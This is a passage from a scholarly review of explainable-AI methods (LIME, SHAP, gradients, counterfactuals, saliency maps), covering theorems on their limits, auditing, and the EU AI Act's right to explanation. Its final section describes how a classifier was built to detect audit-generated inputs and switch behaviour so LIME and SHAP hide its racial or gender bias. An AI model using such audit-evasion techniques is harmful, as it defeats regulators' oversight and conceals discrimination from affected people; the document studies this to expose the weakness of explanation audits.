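Total interpretation raises the question of why an explanation of one thing should help anyone understand another. The authors answer that the two explanations have to be suitably related. The second may approximate the first or be isomorphic to it, meaning that it has the same structure in a different form. Both approximate and isomorphic interpretations can be local or global.

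They define "local" by comparing what two explanations explain. Let E explain everything in a set D, and let E′ explain everything in a set D′. Then E′ is local relative to E if and only if D′ is a subset of D. For example, Newton's law of gravitation, together with the masses of the eight planets and the distances between them, explains the forces between all 28 pairs of planets. A law restricted to the Earth's attraction explains only the forces between the seven pairs that include the Earth. Since those seven are among the 28, the second explanation is local relative to the first.

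On this definition, a local explanation can still cover many cases. An account of the lender's network for all salaried applicants is local relative to an account for everyone, and an account for salaried nurses is local relative to both. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by contrast, local approximations are accurate only for a particular "slice" of a model. The subset rule concerns only what an explanation covers, so its accuracy has to be established separately.

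For approximation, the authors suggest measuring the squared difference between two functions:

∫_X (f(x) − g(x))² dx

Here f is the network, g is the simpler function and X is the set of inputs under consideration. The integral adds up the squared difference between their outputs over X. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. A smaller total means a closer approximation, and if both functions are continuous, a total of zero means they agree everywhere in X. LIME is both local and approximative.

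Isomorphic interpretation is meant to keep everything and change only the form. It has been compared to translation: someone who can't follow a sentence in one language may understand its equivalent in another. Decision trees are natural candidates because, with enough branches, they can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But trees that closely imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Even f(x) = x takes many branches to match closely, because a simple tree gives the same output to every input in a group. Matching this function to within 0.05 for inputs between 0 and 1 takes ten groups, and matching it to within 0.005 takes a hundred. As the tree grows more accurate, it loses the simplicity that made it attractive, and any remaining advantage has to come from people's familiarity with trees.

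### The absolute-value example

The paper illustrates the subset rule with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. A deductive explanation of its outputs uses the function h(x) = |x| as its law and the inputs as its facts. An explanation of only the outputs for positive inputs can use a simpler law, f(x) = x, which gives the same results as h for those inputs. This second explanation is local relative to the first because it covers a subset of the original outputs.

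For positive inputs, f(x) = x matches the network exactly, but for −1 it gives −1 while the network gives 1. If the claim includes the words "for positive inputs", it contains no error. It also escapes Rudin's dilemma, because f matches the network perfectly where it applies but can't replace the network elsewhere. Without that restriction, the claim is false, and tests on positive inputs, however many, would never reveal the mistake.

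The same example shows that an approximation can match the outputs closely overall, and so score well on the squared-difference measure, but still mislead a person about what affects them. Between 0 and 1, the total for f(x) = x is zero. Between −1 and 1 it is 4/3, all of it from the negative inputs. A flat line that gives the output ½ for every input has a total of only 1/6 over that wider range, the lowest of any straight line. Yet the flat line implies that the input makes no difference to the output, which is wrong everywhere except at zero, where the slope changes. f(x) = x correctly describes how the output changes over half the range.

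The local explanation also describes only outputs. A network can compute an absolute value with two hidden neurons, one that passes on positive inputs and one that passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. Another network might do it with a thousand neurons whose contributions largely cancel out. The statement "for positive inputs, the output equals the input" is true of both networks, but it doesn't describe the internal steps either one takes.

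The example shows that a local explanation can be exactly true, but not how to find one. It makes interpretation look easier than it is because it starts with the law h(x) = |x|. Someone with a real network starts with the weights and would have to discover that together they compute an absolute value. After that, restricting the function to positive inputs is trivial. For the mammogram network, nobody has a formula like this to restrict.

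### Prasetya's objection from unification

Whether the indefeasibility thesis holds depends on which theory of explanation one uses. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts it for the four theories above but adds a fifth, the unificationist theory, for which it fails. According to this theory, which Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s, scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few principles. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, for example, account for the orbits of the planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

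Kitcher thinks of such principles as argument patterns, or templates with blanks and instructions for filling them in. A set of patterns unifies well if it yields conclusions about a wide range of phenomena, contains few patterns, and has strict instructions. The template "all A are B, x is A, so x is B" unifies very little because almost anything can go in the blanks. Complexity therefore improves an explanation when it comes from covering more kinds of phenomena, but worsens it when it comes from needing more kinds of premises.

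Prasetya applies these criteria to the mammogram network. The network's instructions are strict, because the blanks accept only numbers that represent pixels. But it covers only the density of breast tissue, and deriving one classification takes a huge number of premises about weights, so it doesn't provide a unifying explanation. Prasetya allows an exception if someone finds a smaller set of principles from which all the weights follow.

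Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede in their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, that long descriptions of a network may unify little. But they argue that Kitcher ranks sets of derivations by how much they improve understanding, and that a derivation from a lower-ranked set is still an explanation. They also think unification applies to whole theories more than to single explanations. They say AI research does have widely applicable methods, such as gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training). Interpretability methods also unify to some extent, since approximating a network with a decision tree works for many networks.

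The first part of the reply works only if a very small amount of unification is enough for an explanation. Prasetya thinks some cases clearly fall short but admits that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so neither side can settle the dispute by citing one. The second part is less relevant to the objection. Engineers can use gradient descent on many networks, which shows that their methods are general, but this doesn't reduce the number of premises needed to explain why this mammogram counted as dense. Both sides agree that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

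The unificationist theory also gives a reason to care how much a local explanation covers. The law h(x) = |x| accounts for every output of its network in one line. The law f(x) = x is just as short but accounts only for the outputs on positive inputs, so it unifies less. Restricting it further, to inputs between 2 and 3, would make it even less explanatory. Under the subset rule, both restricted explanations are equally local relative to h(x) = |x|.

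### Páez: understanding without explanation

Erasmus and his co-authors think that understanding something requires having an explanation of it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, denies this. He proposes giving up the search for traditional explanations of opaque networks and aiming directly at understanding.

His main reason is that scientific explanations have to be true. Philosophers call this the factivity condition, and without it the discredited theory that burning releases phlogiston would count as an explanation of fire. He argues that no one can meet this condition for the decisions of an opaque network. But he thinks that understanding, which scientists often gain from idealisations, need not meet it. He also points out that doctors and parole officers, unlike science students, are not expected to work towards the experts' explanations,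 so they need something suited to what they already know.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez attacks the indefeasibility thesis. Every output trivially has an explanation if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, but he thinks the thesis is false if an explanation is a true description that someone could give. His arguments vary in strength.

Páez says that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because training could have led to many different settings with similar accuracy. This seems wrong, because engineers can read the weights of the network they have, even if the training data doesn't single out one setting. Páez also says that the same inputs need not produce the same prediction, which would rule out deterministic laws. But when he discusses statistical explanations, he says that a trained model does not behave randomly. Chance in training helps determine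 which network the engineers get, but it doesn't stop them from deducing what that network will do.

His objection about laws is better. Hempel said that a law can't merely summarise particular facts, and a list of weights looks very much like such a summary. Erasmus and his co-authors could reply that the weights define a function that gives an output for every possible image, including images nobody has taken. The weights are then general with respect to inputs, but they still describe one artefact that does one job, so they resemble a machine's instruction manual more than the law of gravity.

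Páez also objects to how they use the other theories. Hempel's statistical theory was meant to explain particular events, but they use it to explain the network's overall accuracy. A doctor who asks why this mammogram counted as dense doesn't learn much from hearing that the network is usually right. Salmon's causal theory concerns physical processes, such as colliding particles, whereas the "signals" in a network are numbers. The computer running the network does contain physical processes, but Páez doubts anyone could match them to the mathematical steps.

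The most damaging objection to qualified claims concerns approximation. Páez cites Rudin's claim that surrogates must be wrong somewhere, and concludes that a theory requiring true explanations can't accept surrogates. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 40 per cent chance of repaying and LIME's linear function gives her 43 per cent. Deducing the network's output from that function gives the wrong figure, so the deduction is unsound. Erasmus and his co-authors could repair it by deriving a weaker conclusion, such as that the output lay between 35 and 45 per cent. But they would need to know how large the error could be, and their definition doesn't require anyone to find out.

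Páez judges understanding by success in use rather than by truth. On his account, a person understands a system to the extent that she can tell what would happen if things were different, or can repair, improve or exploit the system. Other people can test these abilities, for example by asking someone who knows only the rule f(x) = x to predict the network's output for 3, ½ and −2. She would get the first two right and the third wrong, which would show them where her understanding fails.

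He thinks simple surrogates of a whole model are the best way to achieve such understanding, because they show how features work together. They need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from Catherine Elgin. He is more sceptical of local methods, which may identify what changed an output but not why it changed. One of his examples, a short list of if-then rules by Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, doesn't quite fit his argument, because it predicts strokes itself instead of imitating another model. It supports Rudin's case for interpretable design at least as much as his case for surrogates.

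Páez thus has a test that Erasmus and his co-authors lack, but he gives no general standard for when a surrogate is true enough and leaves that to context.

### What the definition leaves open

Erasmus and colleagues' main achievement is to show that qualified claims are coherent. On their account, "This explains the network, but only for salaried applicants" has a definite meaning and can be exactly true, even if it can sound like an evasion. Their distinctions also help identify why people disagree about an explanation, since they may have different outputs in mind or accept different amounts of error.

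Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". They observe that computer scientists who try to make a model interpretable want to understand the model, and don't usually have an explanation that needs interpreting. Erasmus and his co-authors could answer that the weights provide an explanation whether or not anyone writes it out. But LIME doesn't use the weights. An outsider could run it on a proprietary model by sending in cases and recording the outputs, without ever having the explanation she is supposedly interpreting.

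If a list of weights counts as an explanation, a lender could comply with a law giving refused applicants a right to an explanation by sending each of them a file with millions of numbers. The paper's reply would be that the law should have demanded interpretability instead, in terms suited to the applicant. This is consistent, but it makes the paper's solution to the puzzle about accuracy and trust mostly a change of vocabulary. A more accurate model need no longer be less explainable, but it may still be harder to understand, and understanding is what the applicant wanted.

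The definition also sets no minimum size for a region. For example, the rule "the network refuses every applicant whose file is identical to yours" is exactly true, and anyone can understand it. It satisfies the subset rule because the single refusal it covers is a subset of the lender's decisions, but the applicant learns nothing new from it. Erasmus and colleagues recognise that explaining a single case is "somewhat trivializing", and note that methods usually then pick out the features that most affect the output. That is good practice, but the subset rule doesn't require it. Their definition also doesn't address how large a region can be before a simple explanation fails, which is a mathematical question.

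The definition also sets no minimum accuracy. A limit on the average error would not be enough, because the errors may fall mostly on one group, as they did with the lender's tree. Squaring the errors before averaging them doesn't solve this. A surrogate that is wrong by 2 percentage points for every applicant has the same average squared error, 0.0004, as one that is exactly right for 96 per cent of applicants and wrong by 10 points for the rest.

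The greatest difficulty is knowing whether an interpretation has worked. Erasmus and colleagues say we can't tell without first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding, and they leave that decision to others. They warn against assuming that only simple or linear models are understandable, though they cite some studies in which people did well with short lists of rules and linear models. They also define interpretation in two slightly different ways, once as aiming at a more understandable explanation and once as producing one. If aiming is enough, a lender can interpret its network by sending applicants a chart that none of them can read. If the new explanation must be more understandable, the lender can't know whether it has interpreted the network until it tests the chart on applicants.

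## Mathematical results on local explanations

The functions x and sin x both have value 0 and slope 1 at x = 0, but at x = 3 the function x equals 3 and sin x is about 0.14. The value and slope at 0 alone therefore don't constrain the output at 3. Similarly, a gradient explanation gives a refused loan applicant only the model's slopes at her own file, so she can't use it to work out what the model would output for a very different file.

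She would know more if she also knew how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most β per unit of x, the output at x differs from the straight-line prediction by at most ½βx². With β = 0.1, the output at 3 must be between 2.55 and 3.45. This rules out sin x, whose slope changes up to ten times faster. With β = 1, both functions are possible and the range at 3 is −1.5 to 7.5, which is nearly useless. But at x = 0.5, the range is only 0.375 to 0.625.

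Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent. The applicant on £30,000 is at 40 per cent, and the gradient there is 2 percentage points per extra £1,000. Extrapolating in a straight line puts her at 70 per cent on £45,000. If the lender guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 0.1 points with each extra £1,000, her actual estimate on £45,000 would be between about 59 and 81 per cent, so she would get the loan. If the gradient could change ten times as fast, the error could exceed 100 points, and she could learn nothing from the gradient about her estimate on £45,000.

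### Informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this idea into a general definition. They begin with the set of functions the model might be, given what a person already knows about it, such as that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. When she learns the output for her own file, she can discard every function that would have given a different output. An explanation then lets her discard any remaining function that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation non-trivial if it removes at least one further function, and informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

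The definition excludes some perfectly faithful explanations. "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is true and depends on the model, but it rules out no functions. The same is true of the rule that the network refuses every applicant whose file is identical to hers, which satisfied the subset definition of "local".

A non-trivial explanation, one that rules out some functions, can still be uninformative because the remaining functions may be just as varied. For example, a decision tree gives the same output to everyone in a group, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. Learning that the gradient is zero at one applicant's file rules out only the trees that switch from one group to another at exactly that point.

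Günther and colleagues measure the complexity of a set of functions by its Rademacher complexity, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes as the set's ability to fit random labels. A coin toss labels each data point in a sample +1 or −1, and a function's score is the average of label times output. The Rademacher complexity is the best score in the set, averaged over many tosses and samples. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has complexity 1. A single function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the labels cancel out on average. With two data points, the set of all constant functions has complexity ½, because the best score is 1 when the two labels are the same and 0 when they differ.

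For linear functions, a gradient explanation is as informative as possible, because the output and the slopes determine the whole function. For the set of all differentiable functions, the gradient is uninformative. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant's file until its slope there matches the explanation. This leaves the outputs at the data points unchanged, so functions that match the explanation can fit the labels as well as the full set can. The same argument works for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because even a tiny wiggle can have any slope.

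SHAP uses outputs far from the applicant's file, which seems to be an advantage, but with 10 inputs it gives only 10 numbers. Those numbers depend on 1,023 unknown averages, one for each combination of inputs that SHAP holds fixed. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels without changing her SHAP values, by putting each data point in a group so small that no file in it shares a value with hers.

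| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for | Added guarantee that makes it informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes | The gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input (for functions with limited slopes) |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-input trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth | The SHAP values stay almost constant across a region that contains some of the data |
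| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth | The precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with limited slopes, if the applicant also learns the score at the counterfactual | No closer point changes the decision, or the new decision holds throughout a box around the counterfactual |

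The SHAP guarantee and the box around the counterfactual come from a later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). Every guarantee in the last column extends the explanation from a single point to a region. Counterfactual methods rarely provide such a guarantee in practice, because most can't rule out a smaller change with the same effect.

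### How much the negative results prove

Günther and colleagues (2025) overstate their result when they conclude that, unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. Suppose a lender truthfully says that 95 per cent of applicants with a FICO score of 649 or less are refused. A person chosen at random from that group has good reason to expect a refusal. Yet this anchor is uninformative for deep trees when measured by Rademacher complexity, because a deep tree could approve everyone on any finite list of low-scoring applicants and still refuse 95 per cent of the group. Rademacher complexity is calculated using the function that best fits the data points after they are drawn, so it measures a worst case that does not apply to most applicants.

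A bare counterfactual is also exact about one file. Under the definition this doesn't count, because a single file has zero probability of appearing in the data. The counterfactual becomes a problem when an applicant acts on it. In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She is assuming that being two years older won't matter and, if she saves a little more than she needs, that $15,000 is as good as $14,000. The counterfactual supports neither assumption, so the theorem's warning is right in this case.

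SHAP values can also differ between models that make the same decision about each real applicant. Suppose a lender's files list each applicant's yearly and monthly income, and the two figures always agree. One model uses only the yearly figure, and another applies the same rule to the monthly one. SHAP gives all the credit to whichever figure the model uses, because it also runs the model on impossible files where the figures disagree. The 2025 paper uses a case like this, with two inputs that are always equal, to prove that SHAP can be uninformative even for simple step functions. The SHAP values would still be useful to an engineer who wanted to know which figure the model uses.

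Under this definition, no explanation is informative to someone who already has the model's weights. Only one function is possible for her, so the set has zero complexity and no explanation can reduce it. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, yet a good summary could still help her understand the model. The theorems therefore apply to an applicant or an outside auditor, but have little bearing on interpretation in the sense of turning a known but unreadable explanation into a readable one.

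"Simple" in the title also covers more models than it suggests. A gradient counts as informative whenever the slope and how fast it changes have finite limits, however large. A smooth network with a fixed number of weights of limited size has such limits over any limited range of inputs. But if β were 1,000, the possible error at a distance of 3 would be 4,500, and the explanation would count as informative but be of little practical use. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation carries. They also cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can be simple in their sense and still do a hard task.

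### Scores that have to add up

A loan applicant may just want to know whether earning more would help her get the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an important group of methods can't reliably answer this kind of question.

Their theorem covers methods that give each input a score and have two properties. The scores must be complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. They must also be linear, meaning that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

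Suppose a model predicts the chance of repayment from income alone, its average prediction is 50 per cent, and an applicant earning £30,000 gets 60 per cent. Completeness requires the score for her income to equal her prediction minus the average, which is +10. Her score is the same whether the model's predictions rise steadily with income, so that a pay rise would help her, or peak at £25,000 and then fall, so that it would hurt her. Given linearity, the same problem arises in models with many inputs, because each input's score in an additive model follows from the same subtraction.

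Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. She has to decide between two possibilities, such as the prediction rising or falling with income near her file, and her rule has to work for every model in the class. Suppose she ignored the scores and said "falls" at random 30 per cent of the time. She would be right in 30 per cent of cases where it falls and 70 per cent of cases where it rises. For a rich enough class of models, no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than such guessing.

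A score of zero isn't safe to rely on either. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of survival. In general, that conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because the output can change steeply with an input whose score is zero. The theorem doesn't show that the conclusion about those trials was false.

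The proof requires three conditions. The input must vary continuously around the person's value, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. The class of models must also contain enough piecewise linear functions that behave in the two ways she wants to tell apart. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and the scores give the right answer for them.

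Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the methods give wrong answers with significant probability for polynomials drawn at random, which partly answers the objection that the theorem describes only the worst models in a large class. A better defence is that SHAP addresses a different question. If the applicant asks how her prediction comes to be 10 points above average, a set of scores that add up to 10 is at least a possible answer, and the theorem gives no reason to reject it, though it would be a mistake to use the scores as advice.

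For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable than SHAP because it doesn't depend on faraway cases. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. The lender could calculate the applicant's prediction at every £1,000 between £31,000 and £45,000, which takes 15 runs, and see whether it rises. This shows only the predictions at those 15 incomes, and the lender would need a limit on the slope to draw conclusions about the incomes in between.

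### The choice of neighbourhood

Methods that fit a simple function near an input need a definition of "near". *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, ordinary gradients and a common way of computing SHAP, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

The choice of neighbourhood matters a great deal even for sin x. A straight line fitted by least squares has a slope of about 0.98 over the range −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.35 over the range −3 to 3. Over the range −5 to 5 the slope is −0.06, so the line falls slightly even though sin x is rising at zero. Each line is the correct fit for its range. Two explanations can therefore disagree without either method having made an error, and a person who doesn't know the neighbourhoods can't tell whether that is why they disagree.

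A local explanation can be both short and accurate if it states the neighbourhood it covers. For example, sin x differs from x by less than 0.021 between −0.5 and 0.5. The saving can be much larger for a complicated function. If a model's output follows a line with a thousand straight pieces, describing all of it takes a thousand slopes and the points where they change, while describing one piece takes one slope and two end points. A local description never has to be much longer than a global one, since anyone with a description of the whole function can add the words "in this region". This mathematical case for local explanations is consistent with the negative results. The short description of sin x includes its range and maximum error, which a gradient alone leaves out and which someone with access to the function had to work out.

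### Auditing explanations from outside

A lender could invent a range or an error figure. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how easily an outsider could detect this. Their auditor sees a random sample of people, along with the model's decision and the explanation each person received, but can't run the model herself. A group of rejected and successful job applicants who pooled their letters would be in roughly this position.

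They treat a local explanation as a region around the person together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule gives everyone in it the same decision. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and the rule is linear. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The local mass is the probability that a randomly chosen person falls in the region. A region that contains only that person makes the loss zero but the explanation worthless, while one that contains everyone raises Rudin's dilemma again.

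The auditor wants to know how many people received explanations with a high local loss, say above 10 per cent. To judge one explanation, she needs other people from the same region. If the region contains 1 applicant in 1,000, she needs about 50,000 files to find fifty of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that she can't, in general, get by with fewer by combining rough estimates from many regions. Whatever procedure she uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which she will be wrong at least a third of the time unless her sample grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest local mass.

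They also describe a procedure that succeeds with enough data. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the sample it needs is of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where γ is the loss she is willing to accept, ε₁ is the tolerance on that threshold and ε₂ is the tolerance on her estimate of how many explanations exceed it. Halving the local mass roughly doubles the data she needs when the second term is the larger one.

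The local mass can be tiny when a model has many inputs. Their example has data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal size, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, they prove that a linear rule in a ball around it has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of inputs. The spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them within a large ball, and a ball small enough to avoid this contains almost nobody. The limit on the mass is 1 in 19,683 for d = 10 and 1 in 1,162,261,467 for d = 20, so with 20 inputs an auditor would need more than a billion files, on average, to find one other person in the region.

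This model is easy to describe as a whole, since its output depends only on the distance from the centre. The local explanations fail because they have to be linear. So a badly chosen form of local explanation can be much worse than a short global one, but the example doesn't show that every local explanation in 20 dimensions covers so few people.

The general lower bound assumes tolerances below 1/48, a loss threshold below 1/3, a local mass that is small compared with the tolerances, and data in which at least one input varies continuously. It proves only that a hard case exists. The explanations in that case are boxes with constant decisions, like anchors, whereas the spheres have linear rules, so the two theorems don't combine to prove that auditing the spheres requires a billion files. The constant in the proof is also small, so with tolerances of 1 per cent, the theorem shows only that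 numbers of files well below 1/λ are too few. It is more useful for showing how quickly the difficulty grows. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no clear way to assign a region or a local rule to a SHAP explanation.

For tables with few inputs, they think anchors can be useful and auditable. If every anchor covers at least 10 per cent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 or more people for each anchor. With more inputs, they think an audit is possible only if the auditor has more access to the model. If she could run the model on made-up files, she wouldn't have to wait for the right people to apply. About 2,400 random files from one region would give her the local loss to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region was. She would have to make sure that the files resembled those of real applicants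 and that the lender had given her the model it actually uses.

Passing such an audit is only a minimum requirement. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that explanations can match the model closely and still mislead people in some other way.

### Explanations from an interested party

The theorems about information hold even when everyone is honest, and a developer looking for faults in her own model has the same trouble with a bare gradient as an applicant does. The problem is worse when the person giving the explanation has something to lose. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, criticise the use of post-hoc methods to meet legal duties to explain, on legal, philosophical and technical grounds. Part of the difficulty is that the results depend on the method and its settings, and the provider usually picks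 both.

A provider can therefore mislead someone without lying. Suppose the lender's model would have approved the applicant if she had earned £15,000 more, or if she had lived two streets away in a different postcode. Both counterfactuals are true. The lender knows that mentioning the postcode could lead to a discrimination complaint, so its letter mentions only her income. The letter contains no mistakes, so neither checking its accuracy nor auditing local loss would reveal what the lender left out.

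A better remedy is to take the choice away from the lender. A regulator could fix the method, the neighbourhood and the number of counterfactuals before anyone sees the results, and require the lender to report every single-input change that reverses the decision. This wouldn't make the explanations complete, but the lender could no longer pick the most convenient one. (Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what they do, which is a matter for experiment more than proof.)

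Günther and colleagues (2026) address a different part of the problem by proposing explanation cards, which give a standard explanation together with its limits in ordinary language. One example, based on German credit data and a decision tree, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other credit make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same advice.

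Günther and colleagues designed another card for doctors who use a model of heart disease. A SHAP chart may show that the values for age rise as patients get older, which suggests that the predicted risk rises too. But they found a patient in their data for whom the chart rose with age while the prediction fell. This can happen because the chart shows only the SHAP value for age, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card therefore adds two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction among similar patients when only age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the chart as a description of how age affects risk.

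They also prove a bound on the error of such a chart. Suppose that within a region the SHAP value of each of the d inputs is nearly determined by that input alone, with an average leftover variance of at most ε. Then a sum of one-input functions matches the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With 10 inputs and ε = 0.0001, the bound allows small interactions to add up to a typical error of 0.1, or 10 percentage points if the output is a probability, which can be enough to matter to a patient.

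A dishonest lender could put false limits on a card, but a claim about a region is much easier to refute than a bare counterfactual, which only someone with exactly the stated file could contradict. Suppose the region on the card contains 5 per cent of applicants, and the promised approval fails for 2 per cent of them. One applicant in 1,000 is then a counterexample, and a newspaper that collected a few thousand letters would probably find several. If the lender shrinks the region to protect itself, the applicant can see that the promise covers very little. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and leave this to future user studies.

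### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Both papers by Günther and colleagues discuss Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact, and the person must consider that impact harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation also requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions.

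In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the Act without additional information. Their theorems, which use Rademacher complexity, give lawyers good reason to distrust a gradient or SHAP chart presented alone, but they don't settle what the Act requires. Article 86 concerns one decision and the system's role in it, whereas informativeness concerns what a person can infer about the model's behaviour on other files. A lender might satisfy much of the article by saying truthfully that the model's score decided the case and that an employee only checked the documents. Explaining the main elements of the decision is harder. If the lender names income and debts because SHAP gave them the largest scores, the courts would have to decide whether that explanation is meaningful.

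The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A bank that bought its model from a software company may not have the access it needs to work out a region of stability or a limit on the slope. Article 13 requires the company, as the provider, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply explanation cards under Article 13, and that deployers could use these cards to write their explanations under Article 86.

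After an amendment in 2026, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products listed in Annex I. Those dates don't cover Article 86, so a refused applicant can't tell from them when she can first rely on it. If her right begins before the software company's duties as provider, the bank will have to explain the model's part in her refusal with whatever information the company has agreed to share.

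## Experiments on explanation methods

The bank can test whatever information the company shares against the model before sending it to an applicant. An engineer can change the model in a known way and see whether the explanation changes as it should. She can also use the explanation to predict the model's outputs and count the errors. Neither test depends on whether anyone finds the explanation clear or helpful.

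### Saliency maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that it is unsafe to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights sensible parts of the picture, as people often do. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines, produces output strikingly like some saliency maps, even though it uses neither a network nor training data. A map that outlines a bird may therefore look convincing only because there is a bird in the picture.

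They devised two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network, which memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

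Plain gradients changed a lot, and so did GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the image, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps changed when the labels were random, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. A viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps remained similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input also shapes the map. For example, if the background of a digit image is zero, the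 digit's outline survives almost any change to the network.

These results rule out guided backpropagation for finding faults in what a network has learned, but they don't rule out local explanation in general, because the plain gradient is also local and it passed. Passing proves little, though, since a program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass both tests.

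Later work mostly supports this reading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, though results can depend on how researchers choose those weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two methods whose maps had kept the outline of a bird or a digit. The modifications removed most of the outline, which suggests that the fault lay in particular formulas. Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects in pictures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from a new image classifier changed greatly when its weights were random.

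### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Suppose a lender wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. LIME creates variants of an applicant's file by adding random noise to the values, and SHAP does so by replacing some values with others from elsewhere in the data. Many of these variants look unlike any real applicant's file.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They trained a program to distinguish real files from invented ones and used it to switch between two classifiers:

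e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. On data about 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, f gave one prediction to every African-American defendant and the opposite prediction to everyone else. The harmless classifier used made-up features uncorrelated with race. Slack and colleagues ran similar experiments on crime rates in US communities and on German credit data, where f decided by gender alone. They report that in all three cases, the explanations from LIME and SHAP made the combined classifier look harmless.

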